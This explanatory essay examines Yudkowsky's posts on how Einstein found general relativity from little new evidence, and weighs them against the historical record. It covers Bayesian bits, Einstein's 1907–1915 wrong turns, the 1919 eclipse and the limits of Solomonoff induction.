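# Yudkowsky's "Einstein's Speed": how much a better reasoner could infer from little evidence

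## Background: how much evidence it takes to find a theory (2007)

*Einstein's Speed* is an essay that the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 21 May 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he then shared with the economist Robin Hanson. In 2009 his essays moved to LessWrong, the discussion site he founded, where most people now read them. Yudkowsky argues that Albert Einstein found general relativity with very little new data because he made better use of the data physicists already had, and that a better reasoner could do the same. Much of the argument depends on a short post from eight months earlier, *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007).

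The 2008 essay belongs to Yudkowsky's long series on quantum mechanics. In his guide to it, *The Quantum Physics Sequence*, he explains that the series defends the "many-worlds" reading of quantum theory, on which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of the world. He holds that the existing evidence should have settled the matter fifty years earlier, and that physicists could miss this while following the scientific method because the public rules of science differ from correct reasoning. Those rules require a decisive experiment as a safeguard against individuals reasoning badly, whereas under probability theory there is a right degree of belief for whatever evidence one has today. On 20 May, in "Faster Than Science", he added that scientists can't avoid private judgement anyway, because somebody has to choose which ideas to test, and there are often far too many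 possible ideas for anyone to hit the true one by accident. "Einstein's Speed" followed the next day, with Einstein as the example. Its argument about Einstein can be worth checking even for readers who reject many-worlds.

### Priors and bits

Take a bag of eight coins, seven of them fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin without looking. The odds that it is the trick coin are 1 to 7, and this is the *prior*: the probability a hypothesis has before the evidence in question counts. Now the coin lands heads. The trick coin was certain to do that and a fair coin had one chance in two, so the *likelihood ratio* is 2 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

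posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

One head moves the odds from 1:7 to 2:7. Three heads in a row make them 8:7, just better than even, and ten make them 1,024:7, a probability of over 99 per cent. An observation that doubles the odds is one *bit* of evidence. Yudkowsky (2016) explains in *Bayes' rule* that evidence is counted this way because taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so three heads are three bits.

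A physicist has no bag with a known number of coins in it. Ten heads in a row fit "always heads" and "heads ten times, then tails forever" equally well. Preferring the first requires a *simplicity prior* (Yudkowsky calls it an Occam prior), which gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. The usual version halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra binary digit it takes to write down. A theory ten digits longer than its rival therefore starts out 1,024 times less probable, and needs ten more bits of evidence to become equally probable.

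### Relativity in outline

Einstein published special relativity in 1905. It assumes that the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a steady speed, and that the speed of light is too. These assumptions imply that observers in relative motion measure different lengths and times. The theory leaves out gravity. In 1907 Einstein took a first step towards including it, the *equivalence principle*. All bodies fall at the same rate whatever their material, so a person in a sealed lift can't tell whether the lift is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space. General relativity, which he completed in 1915, treats gravity as the curvature of space and time. Matter and energy produce the curvature, and falling bodies and rays of light follow the straightest paths possible within it.

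One consequence is that starlight bends as it passes the Sun. *Relativity and Eclipses* (Earman and Glymour, 1980) gives Einstein's two predictions of how much. In 1911, he calculated from the equivalence principle alone that light grazing the Sun's edge would shift by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1916, the full theory gave about twice that, 1.7. With better constants, the figures are 0.87 and 1.74. British expeditions photographed the stars around the eclipsed Sun in May 1919 to test both predictions.

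### The argument of "Einstein's Arrogance"

Yudkowsky's 2007 post opens with Einstein being asked what he would do if the eclipse observations contradicted his theory. Einstein supposedly answered that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky argues that this answer could have been reasonable, even though it seems to put Einstein's own judgment above experiment.

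Suppose there are 100,000,000 possible theories, equally probable at the start, and one is right. Each bit of evidence cuts the field in half, so raising the right one above 50 per cent takes log₂(100,000,000), or about 27 bits. Even a test that a false theory passes one time in a million provides only 20 bits. If every theory is tested, about a hundred false ones will pass along with the true one, so on this test alone each survivor has about a 1 per cent chance of being right.

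Yudkowsky points out that most of the work of finding a theory is over by the time a scientist has a hunch and, on the usual picture, starts collecting evidence to justify it to other people. Singling out one candidate from 100 million as worth attention, which he calls *locating* the hypothesis, already takes about 27 bits of evidence. This is true even if the process feels like intuition, because brains form hunches by processing information, and hunches, as he puts it, "can't violate the laws of physics". So when Einstein first wrote down the right equations, he must already have had enough evidence to pick them out.

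The last step is that Einstein's evidence is unlikely to have stopped at just enough to find the theory. Suppose general relativity is a 29.3-bit hypothesis, a figure Yudkowsky made up for illustration. For Einstein to have found it and yet be only 55 per cent sure, his reading in physics would have had to supply almost exactly 29.5 bits. Going from 10 per cent confidence to 90 takes only a little over six bits, so a theorist whose evidence keeps growing shouldn't spend long in doubt. Human brains also waste much of the evidence they take in, so if Einstein found the theory at all, he had probably seen far more than an ideal reasoner would need.

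Evidence for Einstein's equations before any eclipse could have come from the assumptions behind them. One commenter lists four that fix the equations except for one adjustable constant: the equations hold in every coordinate system; energy and momentum are locally conserved; only the curvature of space-time and the flow of energy and momentum enter, without powers or products of them; and Newton's theory holds as an approximation. Another commenter, Tom McCabe, took the shortness of such lists to mean that the space of theories had been small all along. Yudkowsky answered that this was his own point, since Einstein had the evidence if known facts fix the equations. That seems right for conservation and the Newtonian approximation, which rest on a great deal of observation, but it is less clear for the third assumption. When another reader asked what could have motivated it besides an intuition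 about simplicity, the one reply was that more complicated interactions tend to be unstable. To the extent that simplicity narrowed the choice, that information came from the prior, and the argument then needs the prior to be a good one.

The step about locating a theory is close to pure arithmetic. The step about coincidence is a guess about how evidence arrives, and the historical support for it is mixed. When MinibearRex (2011) reopened the post for discussion in *[SEQ RERUN] Einstein's Arrogance*, the commenter JoshuaZ agreed that Kepler's ellipses and Newton's gravity fit the pattern, but thought combustion didn't. The theory that burning releases a substance (phlogiston) explained why a candle goes out in a closed jar about as well as the theory that burning takes something from the air, and separating the two took long and difficult work weighing gases. A commenter on the original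 post offers another counterexample, George Stokes's 1845 theory of the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. It fitted the known experiments, but a measurement by Fizeau refuted it six years later. One reply in the 2011 thread is that Yudkowsky was describing the minimum evidence an intelligent agent needs, so a field that stays undecided may only be using its data badly. This answers the objection to the claim about ideal reasoners, but it doesn't much support the claim about Einstein.

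Einstein's letters show him in just the kind of doubt that is supposed to be rare. *Einstein's Attitude Towards Experiments* (Hentschel, 1992) quotes one from August 1913 in which he dismisses two rival theories of gravity but calls a third, by Gunnar Nordström, very reasonable. Nordström's theory predicted no bending of light. "Nothing can be done here through theoretical means", Einstein wrote, and he asked the astronomers to decide. In Yudkowsky's terms, he had narrowed the field to two theories and perhaps needed another bit or two of evidence to choose between them. In March 1914, still without an eclipse result, he told his friend Michele Besso that he no longer doubted "the validity of the whole system", whatever the eclipse observations might show. The system he meant was an earlier version of general relativity, whose field equations he abandoned in November 1915.

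### Who heard Einstein say it?

The remark about the good Lord is less well documented than the letter to Besso. Yudkowsky writes that Einstein was answering a journalist, but Hentschel traces the story to Ilse Rosenthal-Schneider, who in 1919 was a student of philosophy and physics in Berlin. By her account, Einstein took a cable with Eddington's results from the window-sill and handed it to her, and she asked what he would have said without the confirmation. She first told this story in an unpublished memo around 1957, two years after Einstein's death, and it appeared in her book in 1980.

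Hentschel doubts Rosenthal-Schneider's story, though some of his reasons are stronger than others. No cable from Eddington survives, and Einstein first heard the news on 27 September 1919 in a telegram from the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz. Direct communication between England and Germany was still practically impossible, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Telegram from Hendrik A. Lorentz to Albert Einstein* (2010). But someone remembering a cable after 38 years could easily confuse its sender with the person whose results it reported. Rosenthal-Schneider also had a motive, since she wanted to show that Einstein was a Kantian who could anticipate experience by reason. The best evidence that the news moved Einstein is his behavior that autumn. He wrote to his mother of "joyous news" the day Lorentz's telegram came, and in October Einstein (1919) wrote home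 from Leiden that "no rational person can doubt the validity of my theory anymore". In *The Times* that November, he said that if any deduction from the theory proved untenable, the theory would have to be abandoned.

A 2003 message to a physics mailing list, *Einstein, Hawking, and a myth about relativity*, insists that the story is true, but its only source is Rosenthal-Schneider's book. Still, it sensibly reads the remark as Einstein telling a friend how confident he was, not as a doctrine that theory outranks experiment. Einstein liked to tease Rosenthal-Schneider, and he may well have said something of the kind. The arithmetic about locating hypotheses doesn't depend on the remark, but the picture of an Einstein who saw no need for the test loses support.

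### Hanson's lucky draw

Hanson objected in the first comment under the 2007 post that most theorists believe they have the right theory, and most are wrong. He argued that Einstein could have been "a lucky draw from the same process", so his being right doesn't show that he had good reason to think he was.

Suppose finding a theory takes 27 bits of evidence and 200 theorists have 20 bits each. Each theorist is seven bits short, which leaves 2⁷ = 128 candidates that he can't tell apart. He picks one, perhaps because it is beautiful, and becomes attached to it. His chance of being right is 1 in 128. The expected number of theorists who are right is about 1.6, and if they choose independently, the chance that at least one is right is 79 per cent. So one or two will probably find the correct theory by luck, and people will remember them as having known the answer, even though none of them had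 grounds for even 1 per cent confidence.

A commenter tried to answer Hanson with Bayes' rule. If only one confident theorist in a thousand has sufficient evidence and is right 95 per cent of the time, while the other 999 guess blindly among 100 million theories, then anyone who turns out to be right almost certainly had the evidence. But this argument depends on the 999 guessing blindly, which nobody does. If they have 20 bits of evidence, they succeed once in 128 tries, and the probability that a successful theorist had sufficient evidence drops to about 11 per cent.

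Yudkowsky's own reply is better. He told Hanson that he picked Einstein because Einstein had "already been 'lucky' once at that point", with special relativity. By the same calculation, a theorist with 20 bits gets two such theories right once in 16,384 tries, so the probability that someone who got both right had sufficient evidence rises from 11 per cent to about 94 per cent. That is probably too high, because the second theory grew out of the first, so the two successes weren't independent. The calculation also leaves out Einstein's misses, including the equations of 1914, which he had been sure were right. Still, a track record is the right kind of evidence to bring against Hanson, and Einstein's was unusually good.

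Luck can also make up only a limited shortfall in evidence, however one judges Einstein. If each of N theorists makes one guess, luck can be expected to make up about log₂(N) bits, which is between seven and eight for 200 theorists. To cover all 27 bits, more than 100 million theorists would each have to propose a different theory. Yudkowsky made this point to another commenter, Tarleton, who had noted that people often propose complex theories that turn out wrong. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that they don't propose "quintillions" of wrong theories for every right one, and that even at ten to one the good guessers must have had a great deal of evidence. On the numbers above, physicists must have had at least 19 of the 27 bits before anyone photographed an eclipse. Arithmetic can't settle whether Einstein himself had 20 bits or 30, because that depends on what he knew between 1907 and 1915.

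## The argument of "Einstein's Speed" and the historical record (May 2008)

In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky argues that hardly any of Einstein's evidence was new. Only one measurement suggested that a new theory of gravity might be needed. The point in Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun (the perihelion) moves forward about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain by the pull of the other planets. As far as Yudkowsky knew, Einstein used that number only at the end, to check a theory he had reached by other means.

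### The closed room

The other route starts from the idea that someone in a closed, steadily moving room shouldn't be able to tell how fast it is going, so perhaps the room has no absolute speed. But Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism contain a fixed speed, the speed of light, which looks like an absolute standard. Einstein reworked physics so that only relative speeds remained, and the result was special relativity.

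Einstein next tried to eliminate absolute acceleration. He thought someone inside the room should be unable to tell whether the room was accelerating north or the rest of the universe was accelerating south. The fact that all bodies fall at the same rate also supported this idea. It would be a coincidence if gravity were an ordinary force, but not if gravity is the curvature of spacetime. Einstein spent several years learning the mathematics of curvature. Then, in Yudkowsky's account, he wrote down the simplest theory that had these properties and conserved energy and momentum, and it accounted for Mercury's extra motion.

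Historians tell both halves of this story differently. *How Einstein Did Not Discover* (Norton, 2016) describes Einstein's work on special relativity as mostly a struggle with electrodynamics that lasted seven years or more. Einstein had plenty of data for this work, because Maxwell's theory summed up a mass of experiments so closely that almost any change to it contradicted one of them. He still tried for years to change the theory, and altered the notion of time instead only in the final weeks.

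General relativity doesn't deliver what Einstein wanted from it. He hoped to show that a body's inertia comes entirely from the other matter in the universe, an idea he called Mach's principle after the physicist Ernst Mach. (Yudkowsky uses the name for the argument about speed, which is really the principle of relativity.) As Norton (2020) points out in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, the final theory doesn't contain Mach's principle, and Einstein eventually gave it up. Our universe therefore lacks at least one feature that he thought a universe ought to have. He also demanded *general covariance*, meaning that the equations keep their form in every coordinate system, and took this to make acceleration relative. Erich Kretschmann objected in 1917 that an ingenious theorist can write practically any theory in such a form.

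### The slower Earth

To show how impressive the feat was, Yudkowsky imagines other Earths that share our history up to 1800. On some of them, physicists keep the ether and explain the shortening of moving bodies as a distortion caused by moving through it. They add one correction to Newton's law to fit Mercury's orbit, and another when precise clocks in aeroplanes turn out to run fast at altitude. After decades of this, somebody notices that one simple set of equations yields all the corrections. People there would insist that nobody could have found the equations from Mercury's orbit alone, not even a "Bayesian superintelligence", a reasoner far above human level that comes much closer than people do to ideal use of evidence. Yudkowsky replies that Einstein didn't need even the evidence from Mercury to find them.

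That slower history is quite believable. Smolin (2015), in *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity*, says that hardly anyone except Einstein thought Mercury's orbit required a new theory. Most astronomers expected an unseen planet or a better calculation to account for it. Meanwhile, several physicists were building theories that treated gravity as an ordinary field within special relativity, which was the obvious thing to try.

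### Learning the character of physical law

Yudkowsky's central claim explains how Einstein could do without the extra decades. Einstein didn't look at how planets move and infer a law that fits. He looked at the laws physicists already had, worked out what they had in common, and used that *character of physical law* to predict the form of the next one. In probability terms, he started with a simplicity prior over possible characters, updated it on the known laws, and then derived his expectations about gravity:

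P(new law | known laws) = Σ P(new law | character) × P(character | known laws)

The sum is over all the characters that physical law might have. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same pattern in 1955 with bags of marbles. If every bag opened held marbles of a single colour, then one red marble from a new bag is good evidence that the whole bag is red. Someone who had never seen the other bags would think this conclusion unjustified. Likewise, Yudkowsky says, what Einstein did looks like magic only to someone who considers the data on gravity alone. Einstein was "still data-driven", but most of his data came from elsewhere in physics.

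One episode from 1913 fits this claim well. Einstein knew roughly what his equation for gravity should look like when gravity is weak, but lacked the smaller terms. According to Norton, he found them by first showing that in electrostatics, the theory of charges at rest, the conservation of momentum ties the field equation to an identity, from which one can recover the whole equation if one knows a single term. He then applied the same procedure to gravity and obtained a unique answer, which was wrong because some of his other assumptions were wrong.

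### How far constraints can go

In *Eliminative Induction as a Method of Discovery*, Norton (1995) describes Einstein as searching through a "chaos of possibilities" by imposing requirements that each eliminate candidates. The elimination can be drastic. If gravity is the geometry of spacetime, it is described by the *metric* g, a table of ten numbers at each point that gives distances and durations. The metric's first and second derivatives determine the curvature, and two quantities built from the curvature can go into a field equation: the Ricci tensor R<sub>μν</sub>, and g<sub>μν</sub>R, where R is a single number at each point. The simplest candidate is therefore R<sub>μν</sub> + a·g<sub>μν</sub>R, where a is a constant still to be found.

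Conservation of energy and momentum requires the divergence of this expression to be zero. By a mathematical identity, the divergence of R<sub>μν</sub> is half the gradient of R, and the divergence of the second term is <i>a</i> times the same gradient. So <i>a</i> must be −½, which gives the Einstein tensor, G<sub>μν</sub>.

This derivation assumes that second derivatives appear only to the first power. In 1971 the mathematician David Lovelock proved that in four dimensions the assumption is unnecessary. If the left side of the equation depends only on the metric and its first two derivatives, and its divergence always vanishes, then the field equations have to be

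G<sub>μν</sub> + Λg<sub>μν</sub> = κT<sub>μν</sub>

where T<sub>μν</sub> describes the density and flow of energy and momentum. Only two constants are left. Newton's theory fixes κ, and observation has to fix Λ, the *cosmological constant*.

A commenter under "Einstein's Arrogance" gave a list of assumptions that ruled out powers and products of the curvature, but nobody there had much of a reason for ruling them out. Lovelock's theorem shows that in four dimensions such terms either violate conservation or bring in derivatives higher than the second, so it's enough to rule out higher derivatives. Newton's gravity and Maxwell's electromagnetism have no derivatives higher than the second, which is the kind of reason Yudkowsky has in mind.

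The cosmological constant shows a limit of this kind of reasoning. Einstein left it out in 1915, added it in 1917 to keep the universe in his model static, and dropped it after astronomers found that the universe was expanding. Observations of distant supernovae brought it back in 1998. Yudkowsky does not count it against Einstein "because it later turned out to be real", but Einstein had added it on the false assumption that the universe was static.

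A more serious gap is the assumption that gravity is the geometry of spacetime and nothing else, with all ten numbers free to vary. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, whose theory Einstein called very reasonable in 1913, described gravity by one number at each point. His theory agreed with special relativity, conserved energy and momentum, made all bodies fall alike, and had Newton's theory as an approximation. In 1914 Einstein and Adriaan Fokker rewrote it as a theory of curved spacetime in which gravity can change only the overall scale of the geometry from place to place. Lovelock's theorem doesn't exclude Nordström's theory, because it has one equation for gravity instead of ten. To a first approximation, it also predicts the same slowing of clocks in a gravitational field as Einstein's theory, so comparing the clocks in Yudkowsky's aeroplanes couldn't have shown which theory was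 right.

Observations of Mercury and starlight could distinguish Nordström's theory from general relativity. Nordström's theory predicts that Mercury's orbit turns backwards by about 7 arcseconds a century and that gravity doesn't bend light. How strongly Mercury counted as evidence in 1915 depends on how seriously one took the idea that an unseen planet was disturbing its orbit. Suppose that under Nordström's theory unknown matter might have made the unexplained motion anything from −100 to +100 arcseconds a century, with equal probability. The observed value at the time was 45, give or take 5, and general relativity predicts 43. The likelihood ratio is then about 15 to 1 in favor of general relativity, or four bits. The range is invented, but on any reasonable choice this one measurement, already known in 1915, provides much of the evidence needed to separate two theories that both looked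 plausible before being checked against observations.

### Einstein's route from 1907 to 1915

Einstein took several wrong turns. In 1912 he had a theory of unchanging gravitational fields, based on the equivalence principle, but noticed that it violated the conservation of momentum. He fixed this by changing the equation so that the energy of the gravitational field was also a source of gravity. The field of a uniformly accelerating room then no longer satisfied the equation, except over infinitely small regions. He had to give up much of the equivalence principle to keep conservation of momentum, a step he wrote that he took "with difficulty".

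That summer Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, introduced him to the calculus of curved spaces. Norton (2000), in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas*, uses the private calculations in Einstein's "Zurich notebook" to describe what followed. Sometimes Einstein started with physical requirements, such as conservation and agreement with Newton, and checked whether the resulting equations were covariant. At other times he started with covariant expressions from the mathematics and checked whether they met the physical requirements. He considered equations based on the full curvature tensor, now the standard starting point, but rejected them because they didn't seem to reduce to Newton's theory.

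They would have done so if Einstein hadn't been too strict about what the reduction should look like. He assumed that space around a weak, unchanging source had to be flat, so that gravity affected only time. The same assumption explains why his 1911 figure for the bending of starlight was half the correct one. It included the effect on time but left out the curvature of space, which causes the other half of the bending.

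In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published the "Entwurf" (German for "outline") theory, which had nearly everything in general relativity except the right field equations. The equations weren't generally covariant, meaning they didn't hold in every coordinate system, and Einstein soon found an argument that they shouldn't be. The argument concerns a region of spacetime with no matter in it, called a hole. If the equations hold in every coordinate system, one can take a solution, shift the gravitational field around inside the hole while leaving everything outside as it was, and get another solution. The matter outside then fails to determine the field inside, which looked to Einstein like a breakdown of cause and effect. He later saw that the two solutions describe the same physical situation, since a point of empty spacetime has no identity apart from what happens there.

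Photographs of an eclipse might have revealed the error in Einstein's early prediction of how much the sun bends light. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post notes that a series of accidents stopped every expedition that could have tested that prediction. The astronomer Erwin Freundlich was in the Crimea for an eclipse in August 1914 when war broke out, and the Russian authorities interned him. With good photographs, he would have found about twice the bending that Einstein predicted. In March 1914, Einstein had told Besso that no eclipse result could make him doubt his theory.

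### "Correction accepted"

Yudkowsky wrote that Einstein completed his years of armchair reasoning without making a mistake that he would have needed more experimental evidence to correct. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in the comments. From what he had read, the hole argument led Einstein astray from 1913 to 1915, and one of the main reasons Einstein changed course was that his prediction for Mercury was too small by a factor of two. Aaronson suggested that perhaps not even Einstein was a Bayesian superintelligence. Someone, almost certainly Yudkowsky, replied "Correction accepted" and added that Einstein wasn't even close to being one. A later edited text of *Einstein's Speed* still contains the original claim.

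The documents support Aaronson's main point, though Mercury's role was stranger than he suggests. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, reconstruct the calculation from some 50 pages of notes that Einstein and Besso made, mostly in June 1913. Their first answer was 1,821 arcseconds a century, and Einstein wrote "independently checked" beside it. Einstein and Besso had made the Sun's mass ten times too large, and since the formula squares the mass, the result was a hundred times too big. The correct figure for the "Entwurf" theory was 18. They tried to explain the other 25 or so arcseconds by the Sun's rotation, but that effect was tiny and had the wrong sign.

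Einstein kept quiet about the 18 arcseconds and kept working on the theory for two more years. Janssen and Renn consider this perfectly rational. A true prediction of 1,800 would have refuted the theory, but explaining less than half of Mercury's unexplained motion was only a disappointment. Norton points out that no other theory could do better at the time. A different problem ended Einstein's confidence in September 1915, when he found that the "Entwurf" equations failed in a rotating coordinate system, so the theory didn't make rotation relative as he had believed. He wrote to Freundlich that the trouble with Mercury must come from the same mistake. By 28 November he was listing the 18 arcseconds among his reasons for giving up the theory.

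In November, Einstein returned to covariant equations and sent the Prussian Academy four papers in four weeks, knowing that the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same problem. On 18 November he reported that the new theory gave Mercury's 43 arcseconds. He could calculate this within days because he reused the methods from 1913. From the calculation he also learned that space around the Sun isn't flat, which doubled the predicted bending of light. The Mercury result came a week before the final field equations.

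Yudkowsky's claim that Einstein used Mercury only for verification is therefore false, and so is the picture of a chain of reasoning without serious error. The claim that Einstein needed hardly any new data holds up well, because astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit since 1859. It also seems right that constraints eliminated most of the possible theories. By the end of 1913 Einstein had three serious candidates: the "Entwurf" theory, Nordström's, and the covariant equations he had put aside. Going from 100 million possible theories to three takes 25 bits, and choosing among the three takes less than two more. But Einstein confidently chose the wrong one of the three. Yudkowsky tells readers not to criticize people who turn out to be right, but to wait for an occasion when they are wrong, as Einstein was in the spring of 1914.

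### Was 1919 luck?

Yudkowsky adds in passing that the 1919 eclipse measurement was too imprecise to verify the theory reliably and had favoured it "essentially by luck". That view was common in 2008 and drew heavily on Earman and Glymour's 1980 paper. The expeditions produced three sets of plates. The best, from a four-inch lens at Sobral in Brazil, gave a deflection of 1.98 arcseconds with a quoted error of 0.12, and those from the island of Príncipe gave 1.61 with an error of 0.30. A second telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, close to half the deflection general relativity predicts, but the British team set that result aside because the images were out of focus.

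Historians have since judged the team more favourably. Daniel Kennefick argues in *No Shadow of a Doubt* (2019) that Frank Dyson, who was in charge of the Sobral data, had sound technical reasons for discounting the blurred plates. A 1979 remeasurement with modern equipment supports Dyson, giving 1.55 ± 0.34 for the blurred plates and 1.90 for the good ones. Even on the original figures, the best plates differ from the half value by nine times their quoted error. The result was rough, but "luck" is too strong a word for it. Einstein was much luckier in 1914, when war stopped an eclipse expedition that could have shown his earlier prediction, the half value, to be wrong.

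### Physical insight or mathematics?

Historians and physicists disagree about what finally got Einstein to the right equations. Smolin, a theoretical physicist, credits physical insight, above all the equivalence principle. He describes the notebooks as pragmatic work with approximations and simple models. In his view, the story that Einstein followed beautiful mathematics is a myth that Einstein himself spread from the 1920s on, perhaps to promote his later research.

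Norton agrees about the early Einstein, who in 1912 dismissed a theory by Max Abraham as made of "nothing but considerations of mathematical beauty" and admitted that it had fooled him too for two weeks. But Norton thinks Einstein honestly changed his mind in 1915, because physical reasoning had led him to the "Entwurf" equations, which he kept for over two years, while the natural mathematical expressions led him to the right ones within weeks. In his 2020 paper, Norton gives much of the credit to the conservation of energy and momentum, which Einstein never gave up. Einstein let grander ideas, such as the equivalence principle, give way whenever they conflicted with it.

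The plain requirements matter most for Yudkowsky's argument. Conservation, the equal fall of all bodies and the success of Newton's theory all summarize enormous numbers of observations, so the part of Einstein's reasoning that held up was also the part with the most data behind it. His ideas about how a universe ought to look helped him start, but several were wrong. This supports the claim that Einstein was using old data well, and weakens the picture of him deciding from an armchair how he would have designed the world.

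### When the armchair loses

Yudkowsky warns that the famous cases make reasoning from little evidence look more reliable than it is, because people remember whoever reached the truth first, who tends to be someone who reasoned from the least evidence. He says that in everyday life people should gather all the evidence they can, and rely on pure thought only where experiments are too expensive or dangerous, or where being first matters. He also asks readers never to forget the famous cases in which armchair reasoning failed.

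In a lecture at Oxford in 1933, Einstein declared that "pure thought can grasp reality, as the ancients dreamed", and cited general relativity as evidence. By then he had spent years looking for a *unified field theory*, a single set of equations for gravity and electromagnetism that would also replace quantum mechanics. He worked on it until his death in 1955, trying extra dimensions and more general kinds of curved geometry without success.

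Einstein was again using the method Yudkowsky describes. He looked for the simplest equations that shared the character of the laws he trusted most, his own and Maxwell's. Smolin blames the failure on the lack of any new physical principle. Einstein had nothing like the equal fall of bodies to guide his choice among the many possible geometries. He also distrusted quantum mechanics, so he gave little weight to the richest new source of evidence about what physical laws are like. A prior learned from two laws will mislead if the next law is of a different kind. The long failure also has to count in the track record that Yudkowsky cited against Hanson's suggestion that Einstein was lucky.

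One commenter asked what percentage of the scientists who tried Einstein's method were right, and nobody gave a figure. Another pointed out that high-energy physics theorists now routinely work this way because they can't run the experiments they need, and that most of them aren't doing as well as Einstein did.

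## "That Alien Message" and "Einstein's Superpowers": the limit above Einstein

On 22 May 2008, the day after *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky published a short story, *That Alien Message*, to show how much more a reasoner could infer from data than Einstein did.

### Decoding the stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential. One night, stars across the galaxy begin to flicker. Each second, a single star becomes 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, in a rhythm that is regular only as seen from Earth. People record the changes as binary digits. After 96 digits they can tell that the sequence is repetitive, because each group of 32 differs from the one before in only seven or nine places. After 16,384 digits the whole sequence begins to repeat approximately, which suggests a grid with 512 groups in each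 row. The flickering stops after 256 rows, or about a month and a half, for a total of 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 digits.

After years of work, two theories remain. One is that the grid is a flat picture of objects in a space with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by a fixed rule. To avoid fitting theories to noise, the scientists sometimes show only the first 32 rows to bright students who have never seen the data, and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

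Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 digits rule out the leading automaton theories. The objects in the picture have moved slightly. A third grid, after another ten years, shows how their motion is changing, and the physicists have to revise their equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. The physicists have worked out most of an alien physics from three grids, about 1.6 megabytes. At the end, the humans turn out to live in a simulation run by slower, less intelligent beings, whom they outwit.

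Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein "did not come within a million light-years" of using his sensory data efficiently. He also claims, much more boldly, that a Bayesian superintelligence watching through a webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It might consider the theory less likely than Newton's, but the theory would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". He says one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

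In *My Childhood Role Model*, posted the next day, Yudkowsky explains why he wrote about a civilization with thousands of Einsteins rather than about the machine. He expected readers to picture the machine as a ghost in a box that couldn't interpret a two-dimensional image because nobody had told it how. He thought they wouldn't try to solve the problem on its behalf, as they would for humans.

But the humans in the story have an advantage over such a machine. One commenter objected that they can analyze the signal only because they grew up in a world with far richer data. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this in the story, where he argues that mathematicians would have invented vector spaces and projections without ever seeing a solid object drawn on a flat surface. That is plausible, but it is less likely that they would have known which mathematics to try first. The scientists look for elegant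 equations of motion because the laws of their own universe are elegant, and Yudkowsky wrote an alien physics in which this approach works.

### How much a binary digit can tell

People sometimes respond to claims like Yudkowsky's by saying that there is a theoretical limit to what anyone can deduce from finite data. He agrees, but thinks the limit is far above anything in the story. He compares it to the limit on a supernova's power output, which is still far too high for a flame-retardant suit to protect anyone.

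The limit works as follows. If a reasoner expects a digit to be 1 with probability p, the digit can provide on average at most

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of evidence about anything. This is one bit when p is ½ and less otherwise. A digit that the reasoner is 99.9 per cent sure of provides about 0.01 bits on average. Redundancy lowers the figure in the same way. If each digit in the story matches the one 32 places earlier in 25 cases out of 32, it can provide at most 0.76 bits. And a digit provides no evidence at all about a quantity it is uncorrelated with.

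Falling moderately short of the limit doesn't greatly increase the evidence a reasoner needs. Suppose an ideal reasoner eliminates half the remaining hypotheses with each digit, and a wasteful one eliminates a quarter. To get from a billion hypotheses to one, the ideal reasoner needs 30 digits and the wasteful one needs 72. Einstein's eyes took in millions of digits a second, so he certainly discarded most of them, but how much he lost depends on how many were relevant to gravity.

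### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's standard for ideal use of evidence is *Solomonoff induction*, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express. Each hypothesis h gets a prior weight of 2<sup>−K(h)</sup>, where K(h) is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that computes it. The weighted sum of their predictions gives the probability of any data x:

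M(x) = Σ 2<sup>−K(h)</sup> P(x | h)

As data come in, Bayes' rule shifts the weight towards the hypotheses that predicted them well.

Solomonoff proved that this method learns to predict any computable environment. Let K be the length of the shortest program for the true environment. M's error at each step is the difference between the probability it gives to the next digit being 1 and the true probability. The expected sum of the squared errors, over an unlimited future, is at most (ln 2 / 2) × K, or about 0.35 K. This is because the true environment is one of the hypotheses in the sum and starts with weight 2<sup>−K</sup>, so M never gives any data less than 2<sup>−K</sup> times their true probability. M's total loss, measured in bits, is therefore at most K more than that of someone who knew the true environment from the start. Pinsker's inequality converts this limit into the bound on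 squared errors.

This theorem doesn't provide a usable method, because no program can calculate M exactly. That would require finding the shortest program for every hypothesis, which no program can do. The theorem also covers only prediction. If two laws imply the same pixels, the data never change the odds between them, so M can predict perfectly without giving the true law a higher probability.

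The theorem also doesn't help much with three frames. K has to cover the camera and the scene as well as the laws of physics. Suppose that takes a megabyte, or eight million digits. The total squared error can then be as large as 2.8 million. Three uncompressed frames from a 640 × 480 webcam contain about 22 million digits, so the theorem allows the predicted probability to be off by 0.35 on every one of them. An ideal reasoner might do far better, but Solomonoff's bound doesn't guarantee this.

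Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a Bayesian superintelligence won't come remotely close to using its data efficiently. The dispute is therefore about how close a real machine could get to that ideal.

### Three frames of an apple

An apple dropped from rest falls 2.2 centimetres between the first and third frames of a webcam video shot at 30 frames a second. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity's correction to Newton's theory is a fraction of about GM/Rc² of the Newtonian effect, where G is Newton's constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. That fraction is about 0.7 parts in a billion, so over 2.2 centimetres the correction is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, less than the width of an atom.

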